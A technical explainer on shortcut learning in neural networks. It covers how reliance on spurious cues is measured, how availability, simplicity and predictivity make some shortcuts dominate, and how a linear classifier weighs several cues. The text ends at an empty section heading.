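# How neural networks come to rely on several shortcuts at once, and why strong shortcuts dominate

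## Empirical risk minimisation, shortcuts and how reliance is measured

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network gets the right answers on its training data by relying on an incidental cue, then makes mistakes when the cue no longer predicts the answer. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can learn to answer "cow" when it detects grass. It will do well on those photographs but fail on one of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others.

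Real data usually contain many such cues, and a network may use several of them, some heavily and others hardly at all. The explanation starts with the training objective.

### What training minimises

A network that classifies images turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible label $y$. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

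$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The formula does not include how the network arrives at its answer.

Suppose a network must classify photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The two kinds are equally common, and 95% of the birds of each kind appear against their usual background. When a bird is too blurred to identify, a network that ignores the background can do no better than assign each label a probability of one half, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.69 per picture. A network that assigns 95% probability to the label matching the background has an average loss of 0.20. ERM therefore favours parameters that use the background, even though changing the background does not change the kind of bird. The same is true for unblurred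 birds whenever their visible features leave the label uncertain, because the background then adds information that lowers the loss.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the network receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Nothing in its training data therefore indicates that the shortcut is unintended. More generally, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) states that under ERM, networks learn shortcut features for as long as those features help with the training objective.

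The justification for ERM assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains. If this were always true, relying on the background would not be a mistake, because the background would still predict the correct label 95% of the time. Test data that meet this assumption are called in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from conditions different from those in training, such as a collection in which half the waterbirds stand on land, where predicting from the background is no better than chance.

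### Core features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines or reliably indicates the label wherever the model is meant to work, such as the shape of the bill or feet in the bird task. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used, such as the background in the same task.

The phrase "meant to work" makes this definition depend on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the goal were to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own appearance the spurious one. The training set alone cannot show which task its makers intended. The survey also distinguishes two origins of shortcuts. Some correlations exist in the world, as with ducks and ponds, while others come from how people collected the data.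 For example, if every waterbird picture in a collection had a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly, but only in that collection.

Terminology varies widely. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that the literature treats "spurious feature" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, though "spurious" more often suggests an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" a feature that a model easily comes to rely on. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioners' faces.) According to *Deciphering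 Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), there is still no universally accepted formal definition. The paper proposes defining a shortcut relative to another feature, as one that the model wrongly favours on examples where the two conflict.

Examples in which cues conflict can show which cue a network relies on. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around, because it had learned locations and ignored shapes. At least three rules would have solved the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would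 score equally well on a test set with the same regularities as the training set. The common practice of randomly splitting one collection into training and test data produces such a test set.

### Measuring reliance

A feature's predictivity is how often it alone indicates the correct label in the training set. In the bird example, the background has a predictivity of 95%. A trained model's reliance on a feature is how much the model's decisions change when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. High predictivity does not guarantee high reliance, partly because features also differ in availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use them.

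MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs containing the word "never" as for other pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that the odds alone are not enough to tell whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. Their test first checks whether the model predicts the cue's label (the one the cue is associated with in the data) unusually often on pairs that contain the cue but have a different label. If it does, they sample from all pairs containing the cue, whatever their label. A language model rewrites these pairs to remove the cue while keeping the logical relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the rewrites. They then measure how much the tested model's probability for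 the cue's label drops. Of ten cues that predicted labels in the data, nine passed the test for the language model BERT and only six for its close relative RoBERTa. Both had trained on the same examples, so the difference lies in the models.

With artificial data, the experimenter controls every feature and doesn't need to rewrite any inputs. Hermann and colleagues generated inputs from two hidden numbers, the core feature and the shortcut, then tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two. Their reliance score is +1 for a network whose decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 for one whose decisions follow only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut can be optimal on the training distribution, so they subtract the score of the statistically optimal classifier to measure only the reliance that the statistics of the data do not justify.

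Reliance is harder to measure on natural photographs, and the answer can depend on the method. For example, researchers have long disputed whether image networks depend more on texture or on shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave standard networks a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, and the networks labelled it an elephant. Such cue-conflict images show which cue a network favours when two disagree, but not whether it would do badly on ordinary pictures without the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly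 on local shape.

But shuffling an image may do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, used a fixed set of handcrafted image statistics to estimate how much each edit blurred the differences between categories, then compared edits of similar severity. All five convolutional networks they tested (the family to which ResNet-50 belongs) now lost more accuracy when texture was removed, reversing the earlier conclusion. They also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion, so matching the severity may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a drop in accuracy clearly depends on both the model's reliance on a cue and the severity of the edit, which makes very different cues hard to compare. This problem is much less serious when researchers assemble the images themselves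 and can paste the same bird onto another background.

Inspecting a network's internal activations cannot replace such edits. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) stresses that a network may represent a cue without relying on it. An analyst can sometimes read the cue from the activations even when it does not affect the output.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Editing inputs shows what a model responds to. To measure how much this reliance hurts accuracy, researchers divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut value. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for two image datasets that have since become standard.

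The first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto scenes from another, with 95% of waterbirds placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The second, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to classify their hair as blond or dark. The shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 images.

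Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset with ordinary ERM. They report average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set, and worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group.

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and a 40% error rate on a group that size lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The networks also classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. The likely reason, which Delzer and Bender describe, is that a network can overfit a few exceptions, learning them one by one, and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

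With $k$ shortcuts that take two values each, every class splits into $2^k$ groups. Suppose there are two shortcuts, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other. Then both match the label in 90.25% of the training examples, only the first is wrong in 4.75%, only the second is wrong in another 4.75%, and both are wrong in 0.25%, or 25 examples in 10,000. A network that followed the shortcuts when they agreed, and examined the bird only when they disagreed, would be right 99.75% of the time on average if it never misjudged a bird it examined, but it would be wrong on every example in the smallest group.

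A flip group contains the inputs, of any class, on which a given set of shortcuts points to the wrong label while the others point to the right one. Two shortcuts give four flip groups: neither flipped, only the first, only the second, and both. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses flip groups to analyse models with several shortcuts. Its theory also requires the core feature to be intact, so that errors in a group can be attributed to the shortcuts.

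Alavi's experiments gave results close to those of the imaginary network. One used a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that agreed with the label 90% of the time. A network trained by ERM reached 98.9% accuracy on in-distribution data and 66.5% on its worst flip group. In another experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial marks, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. It reached 99.2% accuracy on in-distribution data and 0.0% on its worst flip group. All four marks would disagree with the label in only about six images per million, so a training set of 8,000 images would most likely contain no such image. The second result is an extreme case, because the animals were hard to recognise and by themselves allowed an accuracy of only about 73%.

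Worst-group accuracy can miss a decline in performance when there are two shortcuts. The lowest score usually belongs to the group in which both mislead, so a model can get worse on examples where only one misleads without changing the reported score. Studying several shortcuts therefore requires examining the flip groups separately.

### The single-shortcut assumption

For some years, few researchers tested for several shortcuts at once. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues had grouped various failures under the name "shortcut learning" and noted that large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. But the benchmarks were simpler than such datasets. Waterbirds, the most widely used, tests only for reliance on the background, and researchers designed and compared most of their remedies on the assumption that the data held one shortcut.

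In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues called that assumption "tenuous" and dropped it. They built UrbanCars, a dataset of car images with two deliberate shortcuts, and measured the loss of accuracy for each shortcut separately and for both together.

The assumption may not even hold for Waterbirds, because landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds in it and a network can exploit this imbalance too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on a modified version of the dataset, a network without pretraining began by giving every image the same label, so the landbird majority acted as another shortcut besides the intended one.

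Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MiMu* that research still mainly targeted a single shortcut. They trained networks on images that contained both background and watermark shortcuts, and the networks relied far more on the backgrounds.

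## What makes one shortcut stronger than another

Zhao and colleagues call a shortcut strong if models rely on it heavily and weak if they rely on it less. This definition is convenient for describing results but cannot explain them, because it makes the statement that models rely most on strong shortcuts true by definition. To explain why a network uses a background and largely ignores a watermark, or to predict which cue the next network will use, researchers need a measure of strength that does not depend on the trained network's decisions.

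A shortcut's strength depends partly on how well it predicts the label, because under ERM a cue that matches the label more often reduces the loss more. But when two cues are equally predictive, networks usually rely on one much more than the other, and they sometimes rely more on a less predictive cue than on a more predictive one. Other properties must matter too, such as how much of the input a cue takes up or how complicated a rule a network needs to use it.

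### Separating availability from predictivity

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. (They note that an earlier formal definition of strength, by Pezeshki and colleagues, mixes the two.) Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on $\mu$ for positive examples and on $-\mu$ for negative ones. The best guess at the label from one feature alone is therefore its sign, and the feature's predictivity $\rho$ is how often the sign is right:

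$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\tfrac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu = 1.04$. The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9, and the shortcut's was never higher.

The network does not receive the two hidden numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers, $x$, that mixes them:

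$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Each $w$ is a random direction of length 1, and each $\alpha$ is an amplification factor. Amplifying a feature corresponds to repeating it in many places or widening its range. Amplification adds no information about the label, because a classifier can cancel an amplification of 64 by giving the feature a weight 64 times smaller. It therefore makes no difference to a statistically ideal classifier, so any effect it has on a network must come from the network or its training.

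The experimenters can also change availability by nesting a feature, which means passing its contribution through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to $x$. The feature is still present, but the trained network has to undo those layers to recover it.

The reliance score compares the network's answers on the grid of $n = 900$ combinations with the sign of each hidden number:

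$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

The answer $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the network assigns combination $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise. For a network that follows only the shortcut, the first sum is 450 and the second is 0, so its reliance is +1. Subtracting the optimal classifier's score gives the shortcut bias:

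$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

When the shortcut and the core feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks with eight layers relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example at an amplification ratio of 64 with predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut on the same data.

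Nonlinearity also increased the bias. Networks usually apply a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), between their layers. Without it, a network of any depth can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. These linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. As expected, networks also favoured a shortcut near the surface over a more deeply nested core feature when both were amplified equally.

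A researcher chose the ratio of 64, which is large. These experiments show that availability can outweigh predictivity, but not how often it does so in ordinary data.

### The size of a cue in an image

Some cues in photographs are naturally amplified because they cover more pixels than others. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle, whose colour encoded the shortcut, and a square, whose colour encoded the core feature. They placed both shapes at random and varied the circle's size. When the two colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) increased with the circle's size. With an amplification ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

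This could explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, which cover little of a picture.

The researchers then tested the idea on Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where the background matched the bird and fell sharply on pictures where they conflicted. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier would have changed far less. CelebA gave a similar result when the task was to predict the dataset's "attractive" label and the shortcut was whether the person was smiling.

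Finally, they made the background less available without changing how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background, removing the background's colour or fine detail, and adding noise to it all led networks to rely more on the bird. Enlarging the bird also makes it more available, so we can't tell from that edit alone which change mattered. But the other edits left the bird as it was and had the same effect.

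Predictivity matters as well as availability. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) compared two ways of weakening artificial textures laid over small photographs. Breaking the correlation between texture and label reduced reliance on the texture more than degrading the images while leaving the texture predictive.

### Why amplification affects nonlinear networks

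Hermann and colleagues also derived the effect of amplification mathematically for networks with one hidden layer. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so it determines what the network learns.

They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a rescaling of each feature, and called these sensitivities $\zeta_s$ and $\zeta_c$. In a linear network the two are equal for any amplification. In a ReLU network they differ, and the direction of the difference follows a short formula:

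$$\operatorname{sign}\big[(|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c|)(\alpha_s - \alpha_c)\big] = \operatorname{sign}\big[(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2)(\alpha_s - \alpha_c)\big]$$

A result of +1 means the network is biased towards the more amplified feature. If both features are equally predictive, so that $\mu_s = \mu_c$, the result is always +1 when the amplifications differ. If the shortcut is more amplified but less predictive, the result is +1 whenever $\alpha_s\mu_s$ exceeds $\alpha_c\mu_c$, so greater availability can make up for lower predictivity. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the network is biased towards the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as amplified, far below the ratio of 64 in the experiment.

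However, the formula gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives, so the theory does not imply that a shortcut just past the threshold will dominate. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples within each class lie close together.

### Contests between equally predictive cues

Another way to study strength is to make all cues equally predictive and see which one a network uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh et al., 2021) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule they have to work out. Suppose every training picture of class 1 shows a small red square, every picture of class 2 a medium green ellipse and every picture of class 3 a large blue triangle. Size, colour and shape each predict the class perfectly. After training, the experimenters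 show the network a small blue ellipse. If it answers 1, it has used size; if 2, shape; and if 3, colour.

They test the network on all combinations and score it once for each cue, with that cue defining the correct answer. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

On simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, all three kinds of network tested relied mainly on colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer used almost nothing else, while a ResNet-20 also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none of these cues dominated as much as colour did for the shapes. None of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect scores on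 faces in which all the cues agreed, so the networks probably used another cue that the dataset did not label. The order was consistent over ten random initialisations.

In an earlier experiment, Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) found evidence that the order of strength among features exists before training starts. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained a linear readout to recover each feature from a network's internal activations. In untrained networks, colour was easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. After this training, colour was much easier to recover than shape, and shape was much easier to recover than texture. The weaker feature was sometimes harder to recover than in the untrained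 network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A useful measure of a feature's strength is how easily a readout can recover it from an untrained network, because this takes little compute and does not depend on the trained network. But the picture experiment measured only what the networks represented, so it does not show which features they relied on.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the space of parameter settings. They first trained each network to use one cue, on data in which only that cue determined the label. The loss stayed low over a wide region around a network that used colour, but rose steeply around one that used orientation. The researchers then altered each network's parameters by varying amounts and retrained it on data in which every cue predicted the label. Networks that had used colour kept using it even after large alterations, while those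 that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour more often as the alterations grew. Parameter settings that use colour therefore seem to be far more common, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this abundance by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and nobody can calculate this length in general. As a substitute, they shrank a ResNet-20 to the smallest size that could still learn the labels defined by a single cue with less than 1% training error, and counted its parameters.

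| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is the same order in which the ResNet-20 relied on the cues. Earlier work supplies the link between the two. If $K(f)$ is the complexity of a function $f$, the probability that random parameters produce that function is roughly bounded by

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

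where $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. The bound falls exponentially as complexity rises, so complicated functions must be rare. It does not guarantee that every simple function is common. The evidence here is also a match between two rankings of four cues, and it is not perfect: in the retraining experiment, the solutions that used shape were more stable than those that used size.

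### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Researchers first proposed it to explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data still do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argues that the same tendency makes networks ignore useful features. It defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature.

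The simplest feature in Shah and colleagues' artificial data is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one straight cut separates the classes. In a more complex "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the number line, so separating them with five slabs takes a boundary with four pieces. The researchers tested how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling its values among the examples, which destroys its relation to the label.

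In one test, the training data contained one linear feature and 249 five-slab features, all perfectly predictive. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling all 249 slab features had no effect. Yet networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slab features were not too hard to learn.

Similar results appeared with images. Each example paired a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

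Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when a more complex one is more predictive. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that its predictivity fell to 95%, the networks still relied on it alone, although several seven-slab features were perfectly predictive. The networks' test accuracy was about 95%, and tuning the learning rate, batch size and other training settings did not improve it. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in a network trained on 256 examples. It relied more on a linear feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a feature with a predictivity of 0.9 that required the nonlinear "exclusive or" operation.

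Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. If the data contain one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many dimensions of noise, training gives much larger weights to the linear feature than to the slab feature, whose weights hardly grow. The result holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller along the linear feature than along the slab feature.

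Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that such demonstrations lack a general definition of a feature and therefore depend on partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to specify. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. There is also evidence of a similar preference in less artificial images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which texture determines the class. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes across an image, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

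Later work has questioned how complete and how inevitable the bias is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the most important components of networks trained on the digits and photographs, and found that the networks generally do process the photograph. This need not contradict the shuffling tests, since a network can process information that has no effect on its answers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that changing only the activation function could shift reliance towards either half of such an image, but that with enough training the networks ended up relying mainly on the simple features.

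### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts agree on many examples, such as colour, which is easy to read from an untrained network and takes few parameters to learn. But the accounts imply different things about what would make a shortcut stronger or weaker.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of training data to the list. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are poor. For a model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the part of the total that depends on the model is

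$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its inaccuracy. Suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.2 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and costs nothing extra. Colour gives the shorter description below 4,500 examples, and shape gives the shorter one above that number.

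| Account | What makes a cue strong | What should change its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | High amplification and little nesting | Enlarging, repeating or burying the cue |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Easy to read from the untrained network | Changing the architecture or starting parameters |
| Shah and colleagues | A boundary with few straight pieces | Changing the shape of the boundary |
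| Scimeca and colleagues | Few parameters needed to learn it | Making its rule easier to encode |
| Marty and colleagues | A short description compared with the errors it leaves | Adding training data |

These explanations differ most clearly over size. In the circle-and-square pictures, both features were the colour of an object, so the rules for using them were about equally simple, yet reliance depended on the object's size. Counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary cannot explain that. Size is not a full explanation either, because in the theorem of Shah and colleagues the network relies on the linear feature even when its classes are closer together than those of the competing feature. So size and simplicity both matter. Hermann and colleagues cover both with amplification and nesting, but they do not say how much amplification would compensate for a given amount of nesting.

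According to Marty and colleagues, more data makes a network switch from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature only if the core feature predicts the label better. If the two are equally predictive, the network keeps using the shortcut no matter how much data it has. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that a very large dataset can create a new problem by leading the network to learn a complicated shortcut, such as a large set of watermark patterns that reveal where a picture came from.

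Shah and colleagues' results fit this account less easily. Their networks kept using a linear feature with 95% predictivity even though the training set was large enough to learn the perfectly predictive slabs. That may only mean that the dataset was too small to justify the switch, since it can take more examples to favour a complex rule over a simple one than to learn the complex rule.

Batch size, the number of examples used in each training update, may also affect how strongly a network relies on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports less shortcut bias on coloured digits with smaller batches. Its theory predicts that updates based on the whole dataset favour shortcuts, while noisier updates based on small batches favour core features, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two. Shah and colleagues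 tried different batch sizes and still found complete reliance on the simple feature. Smaller batches may therefore reduce shortcut use in some tasks, but not in all.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Hermann and colleagues could set availability directly because they made the data. For existing datasets, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proposes measuring availability with the neural tangent kernel. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs over the data that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In very wide networks, training reduces error fastest along the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. The paper treats each eigenfunction as a feature and argues that shortcuts are the features with large eigenvalues.

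The proof concerns a linear network and data that form clusters. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. Suppose that cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has its centre at $\mu_k$, and that the centres lie in perpendicular directions. If $V$ is the average variance within the clusters, the trained network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

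$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Suppose two clusters contain 45% and 5% of the data, and both centres are at distance 1. If $V = 1$, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large cluster has about six times as much influence. If $V = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so it has only about 1.2 times as much. The paper therefore criticises Hermann and colleagues for assuming that examples lie close together. Real examples are scattered, and without that scatter the size of a cluster would not affect what this network finally learns.

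In this account a shortcut is strong because it holds for most of the data, which makes strength depend on predictivity as well as on ease of extraction. The same is true of the paper's measure of availability. Let $g$ be a list of the labels that a feature would assign to the training examples, and let $K$ be the kernel evaluated on every pair of those examples. Availability is then

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

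where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the kernel matrix. The score is high when $g$ resembles the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. It rose when the researchers enlarged a patch that served as a shortcut in pictures of digits, as a measure of availability should. But it also rose when they made the shortcut more predictive.

A shortcut's strength also depends partly on what the network has already learned. In a task where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, colour had a higher availability score than the true label for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, both early and late in training. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the order was reversed, and the network relied more on the animals themselves.

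On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels had a higher average availability than the true labels. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted. For Waterbirds, the chosen label was positive only for a waterbird on water. Choosing labels this way weakens the evidence because it is partly circular, as is defining a strong shortcut by how much a model relies on it. The difference was also small. On Waterbirds with the usual loss, it was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs.

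The measure can also miss a shortcut if the data contain another one that the network learns sooner. In the modified Waterbirds data, where the birds were smaller, the network began by calling every bird a landbird and only later made predictions based on the background. The background's availability stayed below that of the true label throughout training, yet the network's final predictions on test images were closer to the background than to the true label. The paper suggests that the background prevailed because its predictivity was 95%, compared with 78% for always answering "landbird".

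## How a trained model weighs several cues against one another

When cues disagree, as in a photograph of a landbird in front of a lake with a watermark typical of waterbird pictures, a model's answer depends on how much each cue contributes and how the model combines the contributions. Ranking the cues by strength is therefore not enough to predict the answer. Alavi solves this problem exactly for a linear classifier with one core feature and any number of shortcuts.

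### The additive rule

Each example in Alavi's model has a label $Y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is a list of numbers, one for each cue:

$$x_{\text{core}} = a Z_c Y, \qquad x_j = b_j Z_j Y \quad \text{for shortcuts } j = 1, \dots, k$$

The positive numbers $a$ and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the cues' magnitudes, or the sizes of the signals they produce. Each $Z$ is +1 when its cue points to the correct label and −1 when it points to the wrong one. A cue's predictivity is the probability that it points to the correct label, which is $p$ for the core and $\rho_j$ for shortcut $j$. The cues are independent given the label, so a misleading background does not change the probability of a misleading watermark.

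A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and answers with the sign of the total. A cue with weight $w$ and magnitude $b$ therefore adds $wb$ to the score for the correct label when it is right, and subtracts $wb$ when it misleads. This amount is the cue's salience, $s$ (a factor common to all the cues makes no difference). If $F$ is the set of shortcuts that mislead on a given input, and the core is intact, the margin is

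$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \notin F} s_j - \sum_{j \in F} s_j$$

The classifier is right exactly when $M(F)$ is above zero, that is, when the core and the aligned shortcuts together outweigh the misleading ones. This formula only restates what a linear classifier does. Training determines the saliences, which turn out very differently depending on whether the cues are ever wrong in the training data.

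### Noisy cues: only predictivity counts

Suppose first that every cue is sometimes wrong and that training data are unlimited. The average logistic loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which are easy to calculate. If a cue with predictivity $\rho$ has a positive value, that value is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times as likely under the label +1 as under −1. Because the cues are independent given the label, these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add. A linear classifier can represent such a sum exactly, so training with logistic loss gives each cue the salience

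$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of the cue being right. As with any ideal classifier, it does not depend on the cue's magnitude, because a cue with twice the signal gets half the weight. This may be why the linear networks of Hermann and colleagues, which learned from noisy cues, showed little shortcut bias.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that independent experts of known reliability decide best under this rule, a majority vote in which each vote is weighted by the expert's log-odds of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), which studies how well the rule works when the reliabilities have to be estimated, notes that it is the same as naive Bayes, a standard classifier that treats cues as independent. So a model that weighs independent shortcuts this way uses its training distribution as well as possible, and its errors come from a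 change in that distribution.

The core has no special status in the formula. Alavi shows that, with one core and one shortcut, swapping their names can leave the training data unchanged. On inputs where the two disagree, every answer that is right under one naming is wrong under the other, so any classifier's accuracies on those inputs under the two namings add up to 100%.

Log-odds rise steeply as predictivity approaches 100%. They are 0.41 for a cue that is right 60% of the time, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. A 95% shortcut therefore has about seven times the salience of a 60% shortcut, which is one reason a few strong shortcuts can dominate. Enough weak shortcuts can still outweigh a strong cue. Ten independent shortcuts that are each right 60% of the time have a total salience of 4.05, compared with 3.89 for a core feature that is right 98% of the time.

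### An example with noisy cues

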